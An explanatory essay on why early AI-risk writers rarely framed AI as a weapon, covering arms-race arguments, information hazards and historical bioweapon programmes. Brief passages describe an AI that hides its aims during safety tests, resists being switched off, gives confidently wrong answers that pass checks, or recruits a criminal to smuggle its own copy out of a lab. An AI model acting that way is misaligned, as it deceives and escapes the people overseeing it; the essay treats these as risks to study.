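# Why early AI-risk advocates were wary of describing AI as a weapon

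## Who the early advocates were and what "AI as a weapon" can mean

Between about 2000 and 2016, a small group of writers argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe, even human extinction. They wrote mostly about machines with the wrong goals, and less about terrorists, criminals or armies using AI against other people. Some also believed that dwelling on AI's military power could itself do damage, because governments might start racing to build it and attackers might pick up ideas. They worried about *weapon framing*, which means presenting AI mainly as something a state or group could use to defeat or harm others. They also tended to practice *discretion*, choosing not to publish or stress an idea because of what others might do with it.

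### A small circle of people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, its original aim was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. The word "alignment" came into use only a decade or so later, and texts from the 2000s tend to use the term "Friendly AI" instead.

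The other centre was in Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005. Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), describes an institute that was initially set up for three years and had only three salaried researchers besides its director. AI was not yet its main focus. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* likewise puts the ethics of human enhancement at the centre of the early agenda. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. The chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller in 2014.

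Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong are less famous but matter as much for this subject, because they wrote most directly about rivalry between states. Shulman was a research fellow at MIRI and later a research associate at FHI, according to EA Forum's *Carl Shulman*. Armstrong joined FHI in 2011 to work on technical AI safety. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists Shulman's paper "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" under 2009 and "Racing to the precipice", which he wrote with Armstrong and Bostrom, under 2016.

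Much of the group's public argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* traces the site to Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main contributors. Yudkowsky's posts seeded the new site in February 2009. Sandberg counts Overcoming Bias among FHI's outreach efforts, and Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The advocates read one another, wrote papers together and in Shulman's case worked for both institutes, so their agreement was not independent. In such a close group, a rule about what not to say could spread by conversation without anybody writing it down.

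The early field of AI safety was small and had little standing. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that in 2014 almost all work on AI safety took place at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI, which spent $1.75 million between them. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a later survey of the field's money and publications, counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety startups alone. Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics once drew "sneers of derision", and in its 2024 closing statement FHI described them as surviving "at the margins of a single philosophy department".

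The period ends naturally around 2016. By then, according to AI Impacts' figures, more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes and total spending had reached perhaps $6.6 million. In 2017 FHI held a workshop on malicious uses of AI, which led to a widely read report the next year. It is hard to describe the field as reticent about misuse after that, so the reticence that needs explaining is from the earlier years.

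### Misalignment, misuse and the intelligence explosion

*Misalignment* means an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The term also covers the risk that this ends in catastrophe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, gives a modest example in which a system supplies confident answers that pass human checks, even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong.

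The early advocates had a larger danger in mind, which was that a capable enough machine might take power from people without any malice towards them. Whatever a system's final goal is, having more resources and not being switched off will usually help it reach that goal. In a 2011 abstract on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong added that such a system could look benevolent during safety tests, while it was weak, and do great harm once it was strong.

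*Misuse* is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system that works as they wish. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who gets AI help in attacking critical infrastructure. Their own definition is narrower because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent. That suits a company worried about its customers, but it leaves out a government that builds its own system and uses it to subdue its neighbours, since the user and the developer are then the same party. Much of the early anxiety about AI and power concerned this case, so the wider definition is more useful here.

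Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because a would-be dictator can't use an AI that ignores orders. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that catastrophic misuse requires an AI that is at least fairly well aligned with its operators. This creates a dilemma, since progress on alignment can give dangerous people an AI they can use. They also argue that some approaches to alignment need not raise the risk of misuse. But on this view, anyone who worked on alignment in 2010 was working on a precondition for catastrophic misuse. Real cases may also involve both dangers. Shah and colleagues, for example, imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle a copy of it out of the laboratory.

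The third term is *intelligence explosion*, a hypothesised rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems improve AI systems. The idea goes back to a 1965 paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good, which Yudkowsky quotes at the start of a long paper on the subject. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that is better than people at all intellectual work will also be better at designing machines, and its successor will be better still.

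Suppose human engineers need 24 months to build the first such system, and each system builds its successor in half the time its own construction took. The second would take 12 months, the third 6 and the fourth 3, so six generations would fit into slightly less than four years. This arithmetic ignores limits on actual research, such as chip manufacturing and experiments that cannot be rushed. Shah and colleagues nonetheless treat a runaway loop of automated research as plausible enough to plan for.

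### Drones, criminals and the decisive lead

"AI as a weapon" can mean at least three things, and arguments about whether to discuss it tend to slide between them.

The most familiar meaning is a battlefield system, such as a drone that flies or picks targets with little human help. Shulman and Armstrong thought this was the least important meaning. They argued that automated combat systems do little to upset the balance between leading militaries, because a state slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

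"AI as a weapon" can also mean a tool used by terrorists or criminals. Here the worry is less about the balance of power than about how much damage a few people can do. Official risk assessments now cover this under "malicious use". IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, lists crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks under that heading.

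The last meaning is a lead in AI, rather than any particular device, that gives one state power over all the others. Shulman and Armstrong described how such a lead could grow quickly. A government might run an "AI Manhattan Project", get sole access to advanced systems for a few months or years, and use the time to set off an intelligence explosion. On the schedule above, a rival six months behind would be finishing its second generation when the leader finished its third. Five months and a week later, the leader would have its sixth and the rival would still have its second. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap of many generations was far more likely than any single advance to let the leader disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely.

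To get a sense of how long such leads can last, they looked at nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so the United States had a monopoly for four years. As they partly acknowledged, the comparison also suggests that a lead could be short. Soviet spies helped to shorten the American monopoly, and an AI lead would also depend on how fast the technology leaked. Still, the stakes they described are far higher than those of any drone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, citing the philosopher Simon Friederich, reach a similar conclusion without assuming an arms race. They argue that whoever held a near-monopoly on aligned, superhuman AI might have far more power than any present technology confers, and they doubt that any human could be trusted with it.

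A reason for keeping quiet about one of these need not apply to the others. Armies already buy drones, so an essay would not alert them to the idea. With criminals, the fear is that a text supplies a method or a promising hint, so the detail matters most. A general warning that AI may help people make pathogens gives away much less than a set of instructions would. With a decisive national lead, the general claim alone may do the harm by convincing a minister that such a lead can be won, though the same claim is close to useless to a criminal without a national budget. Someone could consistently campaign against armed drones and still refuse to say in public that the first state to build advanced AI might dominate the rest.

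Shulman and Armstrong said this publicly on a blog in 2011, so any discretion the group practised did not amount to complete silence.

### Two questions, one of them hard

Whether the reasons for discretion were good is a separate question from whether they shaped what these people wrote. The reasons could have been poor and still greatly influenced the writing, or sound and changed nothing, if the writers would have concentrated on misalignment anyway because they thought it the bigger danger.

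The first question can be examined by setting out the arguments and checking their premises. The second is harder because writers who kept quiet out of discretion would have left little evidence of it. In 2010, a writer who thought terrorists with AI were a minor problem would hardly have mentioned them, and neither would one who thought they were a serious problem but dangerous to discuss. Their published work could be identical. Sandberg writes that FHI's focus was "mainly on risk purely from AI systems with no human maliciousness", which confirms the emphasis but is equally consistent with either reason for it.

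Telling them apart requires private drafts, letters, stated policies or testimony, and each has its problems. Timelines Wiki notes that Shulman apparently keeps a folder of hundreds of unpublished blog drafts. The folder shows how partial the public record is, but it doesn't prove that he held the drafts back strategically, since most people leave drafts unfinished for ordinary reasons. AI Impacts provides somewhat more direct evidence. It attributes the shortage of public outreach on AI safety largely to all the organisations "stepping carefully" to avoid messages that might frame the issues unhelpfully. So caution about framing existed by early 2017, and it reduced what the public heard. But the remark does not mention weapons, and the organisations could equally have been worried about killer-robot headlines.

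Testimony given years later can also be unreliable, because a person whose silence about misuse now looks like an oversight has a motive to remember it as prudence. Even honest memories fade, including memories of things that were never secret. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) returned to an old dispute over MIRI's plan to build a safe AI itself and found that what had been common knowledge on LessWrong twelve years earlier now took "hard-to-find evidence" to establish. A commenter who had spent years around MIRI's researchers disputed that this had been the plan. Wei Dai also recalled that Yudkowsky had kept one part of a later version of the plan secret, but could no longer remember why and so did not know whether it was all right to talk about it.

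## What early writers said about terrorists, militaries and arms races

Memories are poor evidence of why people kept quiet, but the published texts can show whether they did. Between 2004 and 2014, the advocates and a few outsiders who took them seriously wrote about al-Qaeda, arms control, nuclear monopolies and a war with China. They had different kinds of weapon in mind and disagreed about how much of the danger came from them.

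### Al-Qaeda's programmers

Early work on AI risk began with the machine's own behaviour. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky asked whether an artificial mind at or above the human level would act benevolently, and how to design one that would. Other people wanted to know who would own it. Yudkowsky answered them in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he proposed that a superintelligence should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. A man who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond really wants box B if the diamond is there. The proposal extends that idea to the whole species.

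Yudkowsky wrote that people occasionally asked him, "What if al-Qaeda programmers write an AI?" He replied that the solar system would end up covered with tiny copies of the Qur'an.

The joke rests on an argument that terrorists would find it as hard as anyone else to specify an AI's goal. Earlier in the paper, Yudkowsky had described two well-meant designs that go wrong. An AI built to get people to press a reward button might fill the solar system with representations of reward, and one trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. In both cases the programmers wanted something harmless, but the AI pursued a crude substitute for it without limit. Until somebody solves the technical problem of specifying goals, he wrote, the designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome".

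If the builders' intentions don't matter, the remaining question is who will build advanced AI first. Yudkowsky thought academic and corporate researchers were far more likely to do so. He wrote that he would worry about terrorists only after he had stopped worrying about gifted, well-meaning young academics whose AI projects had millions in venture capital.

He also thought people asked the question because it gave them an excuse to go back to "screaming about politics", which he thought felt like progress to brains that evolved in tribes of two hundred. He took this sort of distraction seriously enough to charge for it on SL4, a mailing list about the subject. Anyone who wanted to argue there about what kind of world his proposal would produce first had to donate to the Singularity Institute, either $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. Technical discussion and pointing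 out problems stayed free. He complained throughout that people were wasting their time, and did not suggest that talking about terrorists would give terrorists ideas.

The short answer covers only terrorists who write an AI themselves, and one powerful enough to rearrange the solar system. It leaves out a group that gets hold of a weaker, mostly obedient system built by someone else, and a group that steals a finished superintelligence after its makers have solved the technical problem. These distinctions may have seemed trivial in 2004, because there were no such systems to steal. But the present-day worry about terrorists and AI is mostly about people using systems that somebody else built.

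Yudkowsky also considered a harder case, one of full misuse, in which the terrorists can solve the technical problem and build an AI that does what they want. He argued that humanity would not automatically be lost. People careful enough to get that far, he supposed, would also be afraid of their own mistakes. One of them might ask what advice would keep an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence from ruining the future of Islam. Telling him to study the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. The advice would have to be something that each side could accept from the other, such as not trusting your present opinions and asking what all of humanity would want on reflection. Yudkowsky said he followed the advice he would give to the terrorists, so both sides would arrive at roughly his own proposal.

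The argument is ingenious, but it assumes that people who are cautious about the technology will also be morally cautious. Yudkowsky's character Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, is a counterexample. Yudkowsky excluded projects run by people like Dennis before asking whether the others would have anything to fight over, and even then he admitted that he didn't know. A competent Dennis is the central case of misuse, and the paper does very little to address it.

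Rivalry did influence the design, though. One of Yudkowsky's stated reasons for consulting everybody's wishes was to avoid "creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight" over the AI's starting point. If the first superintelligence will serve whoever programs it, everyone has a reason to seize it, but they have much less reason if it will serve everyone regardless of who programs it. So Yudkowsky was already concerned about a struggle for control over AI in 2004, but he ranked it below the problem of controlling AI at all.

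### Mistakes before malice

Yudkowsky next reached a wider academic audience with two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković (Oxford University Press, 2008). He began one of them, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), by observing that few people would prefer to destroy the world. Even the usual villains, such as faceless corporations and reckless scientists, "require a world in which to achieve their goals". He reasoned that if humanity dies out, the people responsible will probably be surprised.

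The other chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), applied this to AI. Yudkowsky argued that few people would push a button they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe, but many might push one they confidently believed did something else. He thought people were unusually prone to such false confidence about AI.

This comes close to an explicit reason for ranking misalignment above misuse. The argument is strong for extinction, which almost nobody wants, but weak for conquest. A government that hopes to rule the world needs the world to survive, but that gives it no reason to avoid building the means to rule.

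Yudkowsky came nearest to the question of conquest when he distinguished technical failures, where an AI doesn't work the way its makers think it does, from philosophical failures, where it works as designed but the design was a bad idea. His example of a philosophical failure was an AI programmed to bring about communism, libertarianism, or whatever system the programmers favoured. To everyone who had not asked for that system, this would look a lot like misuse, but Yudkowsky analysed it as an honest mistake. The programmers have specified a means instead of an end, so the AI can't abandon the system if it finds that the system makes people miserable. He compared them with the first communists, who were idealists and did not have Soviet Russia to warn them, and remarked that people who cause huge catastrophes need not be evil.

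The chapter also describes a decisive lead, but one held by a machine rather than a nation. Yudkowsky wrote of a "first-mover effect", meaning that the future might depend mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some critical threshold. He illustrated such a threshold with the atomic pile that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile, each splitting atom sets off some average number of further splits. The reaction dies out if that number is below one and can keep growing if it is above one. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, the chain ends after about 1,700 of them. At 1.0006, it can keep growing until something else stops it. A project only slightly ahead of its rivals could therefore cross the threshold first and then leave them far behind.

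Yudkowsky used Fermi's pile to explain how quickly AI could become more capable, not to present AI as a weapon, although the pile was part of the programme that built the atomic bomb. He mentioned nuclear proliferation to point out that inspectors can keep track of plutonium, whereas the raw materials for AI are in everyone's wristwatch and dishwasher. He described marching robot armies as something storytellers imagine, and thought an unfriendly AI with advanced nanotechnology would have no use for them. Battlefield weapons and terrorists play almost no part in his account of the danger. The decisive lead plays a large part, but he worried much more about what kind of mind would hold it than about which government had paid for it.

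### Who would agree to slow down?

If the most likely disaster is a mistake, it seems natural to slow down and take more care, but competition between countries could make that difficult. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) starts from proposals to regulate AI so that there would be more time to make it safe. Believers in a coming intelligence explosion had replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman examined how far that comparison holds. The words "arms control" in his title suggest that he was open about the military side of AI, but he treated military rivalry mainly as an obstacle, because it might deny people the time they need.

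The following year a law professor at Northwestern University defended roughly the position Shulman had been examining. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, opened with two newspaper stories, one about machines surpassing human intelligence and one about computer-driven warfare, including the Predator drones that the United States was using to kill terrorists. He saw in them two fears that might lead to regulation. The first was that machines would escape human control, and he argued that AI need not pose that threat. The second was about military uses, which he treated as unavoidable. He concluded that because AI is so central to modern military power, giving it up or holding it back "would empower the worst nations on earth".

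McGinnis was outside the small circle around the two institutes, and his article presents AI as a weapon more plainly than any other writing of the period. He put military power first and argued that it decides which policies are possible. Yet he recommended government support for "friendly AI", the kind that will not endanger humans, rather than a crash programme of military AI. One of his reasons was that AI could help people analyse the risks of nanotechnology and biotechnology. His proposal was close to what Yudkowsky's institute was asking for. His view of AI as a weapon left room for safety research but ruled out slowing AI development.

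Some American soldiers reasoned the same way. In a footnote to a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers described discussing the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. Brian Tomasik later quoted the footnote in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* (2013). Somebody asked whether the American government might try to prevent advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people realized what an intelligence explosion could do. So the advocates could not have kept this idea from the American military, because its future officers had already reached it in their discussion with Chalmers.

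Shulman and Armstrong took up the same reasoning in 2011. They feared that a state might use an AI Manhattan Project to speed past its rivals, but most of what they wrote was about accidents. They found little evidence in nuclear history about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. Scientists on the original Manhattan Project considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations at the time made this look extremely improbable, and a formal study confirmed the result in 1946, after the tests. Because the risk looked so small, nobody had to choose between accepting a large risk and giving up the bomb.

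Shulman and Armstrong expected countries developing AI to face that choice. An accident would threaten all of humanity, while most of the benefit of being first would go to the winner. A country with a twentieth of the world's people would get nearly all of the benefit if it won, but if it cared only about its own citizens, it would count only a twentieth of the deaths in an accident.

They also explained why speed and safety might pull against each other in the first place. More computing power lets an AI run faster or in more copies, which accelerates research but leaves people unable to follow what it is doing. An AI that makes decisions at that pace needs very general decision procedures, and those are harder to predict and constrain. A careful state would hold back at each of these steps. States with the most optimistic view of the risk, or the most cavalier attitude to it, would tend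 to pull ahead. (With Bostrom, the two later worked this into the model in "Racing to the precipice".)

Early writers were ambivalent about an AI treaty. The case for one seemed stronger than with nuclear weapons, because deterrence has made an additional nuclear power tolerable, whereas merely developing an AI capable of an intelligence explosion would put every country at risk. But AI has enormous civilian benefits, and the research is easy to hide because it needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines across the whole territory of every member state. A country that cheated successfully might also become strong enough to ignore the sanctions. A participant in the discussion under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* recalled that Shulman had suggested lie detection and other advanced transparency measures, but doubted that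 governments would accept them.

Shulman and Armstrong thought early AI systems might offer one way out by giving some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those powers might then enforce safety rules on everyone else. This is an odd hope, because domination by one power is one of the two dangers they set out to describe. But it shows that they had thought about a decisive national lead in some detail, both as a threat and as a possible remedy.

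They put the accident first, writing that it "deserves special attention" because it threatens extinction. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed billions would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas AIs that killed billions probably would not. The AIs would remain, but perhaps without play, love or happiness. They then conceded that a national monopoly might also have permanent consequences, including a totalitarian state that never ends. This concession deserved more space, because if the accident comes first for what future generations would lose, a permanent tyranny is a similar kind of loss. The ranking then depends on how likely each outcome is, which they did not estimate.

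A reader who replied to the abstract asked whether a race between corporations deserved attention too, and suggested that IBM might be the one to destroy humanity. The question was fair, because Shulman and Armstrong had written almost entirely about states. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and says neither is meaningfully regulated.

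### A president gives orders

The economist James Miller gave the most lurid account in his popular book *Singularity Rising* (2012). He posted passages from its fifth chapter in the comments under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. Miller wrote that an obedient superintelligence would give a country control of everything and so be "far more militarily useful than mere atomic weapons". The first country to have one could also shut down its rivals' projects. Rivals might therefore race as fast as they could, even knowing that haste could produce a machine that destroys the world. Miller compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

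He then imagined the orders that an American president might give. In one scenario, the Chinese programme has only twenty software engineers, too few for spies to infiltrate. The president considers mutual inspection, realises that each side would build a fake programme for the other to inspect, and tells the generals to proceed quickly. In another, the Chinese project is large enough to find and is set to finish a few months before the American one, so the president orders the generals to bomb it. He plans to tell Beijing that the American team works from submarines that China can't detect, and that the United States will treat the Chinese extremely well after the Singularity if they do not strike back.

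In the last scenario, which is much worse, American experts use spies' reports to estimate a 20% chance that China's AI will wipe out humanity. The president telephones the Chinese premier and urges him to slow down. The premier denies having a programme and probably thinks the warning is a trick. The president admits that he would have been willing to deceive him. The spies can't find the laboratory, so the president orders an attack on China with a thousand hydrogen bombs. He expects the retaliation to kill off the human race eventually unless an American superintelligence can clean up the fallout and engineered germs. He is 90% confident of having one within 15 years, and with China gone, his team can spend a decade making it safe. He says it is his moral duty to accept the deaths of more than a billion people for the sake of trillions who might live later.

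His own estimates are not reassuring. Being 90% confident leaves a one-in-ten chance that no superintelligence arrives in those 15 years, compared with the one-in-five chance of extinction he is trying to avert, and his own machine could also go wrong. In the earlier scenarios he wants to win, but in this one he goes to war because he believes that the Chinese system is misaligned, or may well be. This complicates the view that it is safer to talk about accidents than about weapons, because a government convinced that its rival's AI could kill everyone also has a reason to attack.

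Miller's book comes as close as any of these texts to treating a decisive national lead in AI as the main danger. In it, the AI stays under its makers' control, at least if they have taken their time, and states do most of the killing. The book was written for the general public, so the subject did sometimes receive prominent attention.

### The strategic chapter of *Superintelligence*

In the far more widely read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) called the third kind of weapon a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He discusses this possibility throughout the book, but the AI itself may be the one that gains the advantage.

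In his fourteenth chapter, on strategy, Bostrom argued that a project that fears being overtaken will tend to hurry and to invest less in controlling its AI. He also considered open conflict between nations, as in Miller's scenario. If one nation pulls ahead in a race, the other may be tempted to strike before it loses for good, and the leader, expecting this, may be tempted to strike first. Bostrom thought corporate laboratories or university teams would do each other much less direct violence than states, but that a race among them could turn out almost as badly, because most of the expected harm comes from neglected precautions. Hostility would also make rivals less willing to share ideas about how to control the machines. He favoured collaboration between projects for both reasons.

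Readers did not see *Superintelligence* as a book about war. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in the journal *Futures*, described three parts, matching the subtitle, on the paths to superintelligence, its dangers and possible strategies. The charity evaluator GiveWell recommended it to people new to the subject and, in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, described it as paying particular attention to one kind of accident risk. That description is accurate, and a preemptive strike does not come up until most of the way through the book.

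The institute's own literature had the same proportions. In 2010, a year after his paper on arms control, Shulman wrote a short introduction to the institute's work with Yudkowsky, Salamon and three others. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion. That wording would cover a war over AI, but few newcomers would guess that it did.

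The claim that early advocates avoided describing AI as a weapon is too broad. They discussed arms races openly, under their own names, and usually as something that would make an accident more likely. They paid much less attention to terrorists. After the al-Qaeda passage of 2004, none of these writers spent long on criminals or small groups using AI as a tool, and on that subject they do seem to have been silent, whatever the reason. Most of them did discuss military competition but avoided making it their main message. Tomasik suggested in 2013 that "we may not want to popularize the arms-race consideration too openly", but even he did so in a public essay with the words "AI arms race" in the title.

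## How drawing attention to a danger can increase it

In 2013 Tomasik was reluctant to popularise an idea that he thought was true and that specialists already knew. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) had already given this kind of worry a name. It defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The research group Convergence Analysis points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. But the group advises against using the label when nobody has a specific harm in mind, because then all of biology would qualify.

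### Two sentences, classified

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the kind of information being shared, which is specific in a *data hazard*, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, and general in an *idea hazard*, such as the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb. A well-prepared team may need only the general idea, without the details, and sometimes just seeing that something is possible is enough to make a team start working on it.

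An *attention hazard* arises when someone points out ideas or data that are already public, because many people who could have found them had not noticed them. A *signalling hazard* comes from what people reveal about themselves by raising a subject. In Bostrom's example, a topic attracts cranks, so able researchers avoid it to protect their reputations, and an important field may go unstudied. Early writers on AI risk had some experience of this.

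Bostrom catalogued these harms without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of openness, so calling a sentence an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it.

The claim that a lead in AI could disarm a nuclear rival is an idea hazard for a minister who has never thought of it, even though it contains no data on how to do it. Once Shulman and Armstrong had discussed the possibility on a public blog in 2011, repeating it was mainly an attention hazard. If an American defence secretary made the claim, it would also be a signalling hazard, because Chinese officials might infer what the United States was planning. An obscure blogger who made it would mostly risk not being taken seriously.

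The statement "AI could help a small group attack a city" is almost entirely an attention hazard, because it names no method and the idea that a powerful general-purpose tool could help attackers is fairly obvious. Naming a particular method that few people had considered would create an idea hazard. Adding the genetic sequence of a pathogen would create a data hazard.

Both sentences use "could", and in 2011 nobody knew whether the first was true. If a lead in AI can't disarm a nuclear power, the first sentence falls outside Bostrom's definition, but a minister who believed it might spend as much money as if it were true. Exaggeration misleads people about which dangers are large, so some prepare for the wrong attack and others pursue the wrong weapon. Critics can at least try to correct an exaggeration, but they have no such remedy when the dangerous claim is true.

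### Narrowing the search

Bostrom explained attention hazards from an attacker's side. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task" to find the best one. When experts publicly agree on which attack worries them most, they do part of that search for him. Bostrom concluded that the better defenders get at identifying their greatest weaknesses, the more their conclusions may help an enemy.

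An example with invented numbers illustrates how a warning could increase a danger. Suppose a group can think of 50 methods of attack, one of them catastrophic, and has time to investigate two. If it chooses blindly, it has a 4% chance of investigating the catastrophic one. If experts publicly narrow the list to five methods that include it, the chance rises to 40%. If there is an even chance that the group dismisses the experts as scaremongers and chooses blindly anyway, the figure falls to 22%. If the group also has only a 1% chance of making the catastrophic method work after finding it, the warning raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 0.04% to 0.22%.

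A warning can do this kind of harm only if its audience doesn't already know about the option or hasn't noticed its importance, believes the speaker, and is able to act. All three conditions must hold, so a warning is unlikely to do harm if any one of them is unlikely. Terrorists usually have trouble acting on what they learn. A defence ministry has money and engineers, but it also employs people to study new weapons, so it is less likely to learn anything new from a warning.

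The arithmetic leaves out the defenders, who also have to search. Health officials and security engineers can also learn from a public warning where to look, and they may be able to act sooner than the attackers. Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

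### Al-Qaeda and the bag of sugar

The best evidence that warnings can attract attackers comes from al-Qaeda. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the head of the group's military committee, Muhammad Atef, about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that despite the weapons' extreme danger, al-Qaeda had become aware of them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them from easily available materials. The journalist Alan Cullison found the message on one of two computers he bought in Kabul from a seller who claimed they had been stolen from Atef's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message at length.

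An attacker privately described an attention hazard to a colleague. His account deserves more weight than a public boast would, because the attacker had no obvious reason to make Western officials look careless.

It is less clear which warning Zawahiri had in mind. In November 1997 the American defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, linked the remark to this broadcast. The Combating Terrorism Center article treats the link only as a possibility and mentions a report that a photograph of Cohen with the sugar had turned up in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve-gas attack on the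 Tokyo subway in 1995.

Al-Qaeda was interested in weapons of mass destruction before Zawahiri wrote. It had a committee for them, and in 1998 bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty. So the warnings probably directed an existing ambition towards biological weapons.

The warnings also misled Zawahiri. Leitenberg describes Cohen's claim as greatly exaggerated, and Zawahiri had come to believe that biological weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones. He singled out the Western claim that such weapons were simple to make, which al-Qaeda found to be wrong. Because some of the information was false, the memo is an awkward example of an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. It also suggests that the most dangerous part of a warning may be the claim that anyone could do this. Experts may be tempted to include this claim because it makes officials pay attention.

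The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri's first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The next man in charge had only a bachelor's degree, and the American-led invasion in 2001 forced him to abandon his laboratory in Kandahar. Leitenberg concluded that the group had apparently not begun laboratory work. But an American government commission reported in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than analysts had thought before the invasion.

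Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than al-Qaeda, but when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it had only a harmless strain used in vaccines. Looking back at Aum, CTC Sentinel (2026) concludes that even terrorists with real scientific knowledge and considerable funds failed to build true weapons of mass destruction. Al-Qaeda seems to have noticed and believed the warnings, but it couldn't do much about them.

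### A ban as an advertisement

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025), the Japanese delegation's report on the treaty inspired Shiro Ishii, an army doctor and microbiologist. Ishii argued that biological weapons must have significant potential, or nobody would have prohibited them. He then studied other countries' efforts and persuaded the army that Japan risked falling behind.

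This story rests on weaker evidence than the one about al-Qaeda. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program*, even Tsuneishi (2005), a leading specialist on the subject, writes only that "it is said" that the protocol first convinced Ishii. The Los Angeles Times' *Faustian Deals, ‘Factories of Death’ in WWII*, a report on a book about Ishii's programme, gives a different motive, that he came to see germs as a cheap and effective battlefield weapon. Both accounts could be true, since the protocol might have first interested him in germ weapons and their cheapness might have kept him working on them.

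The idea was not new. Germany had tried to infect its enemies' horses with anthrax and glanders during the First World War, and the Soviet Union set up its own research programme as early as 1925. The protocol was therefore at most an attention hazard. Ishii reasoned like Bostrom's imagined adversary, who concludes from an attempt at censorship that the secret must be worth having.

Unlike Zawahiri, Ishii could act, and by the end of 1939 his network of units had a staff of 10,045. But its weapons disappointed the army. In October 1940 heavy bombers dropped plague-infected fleas on Ningbo, causing an epidemic that killed 106 people. Tsuneishi considers the attack a military failure given the risks of the low-altitude flight. In 1942 the unit's attacks in Zhejiang province made more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers ill and killed over 1,700 of them.

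Yet a state can evidently do terrible harm with a weapon its own generals consider a failure. About 3,000 prisoners died at the network's main site, and Grunden and Tuovinen estimate that Japan's biological warfare caused tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of casualties, most of them civilians.

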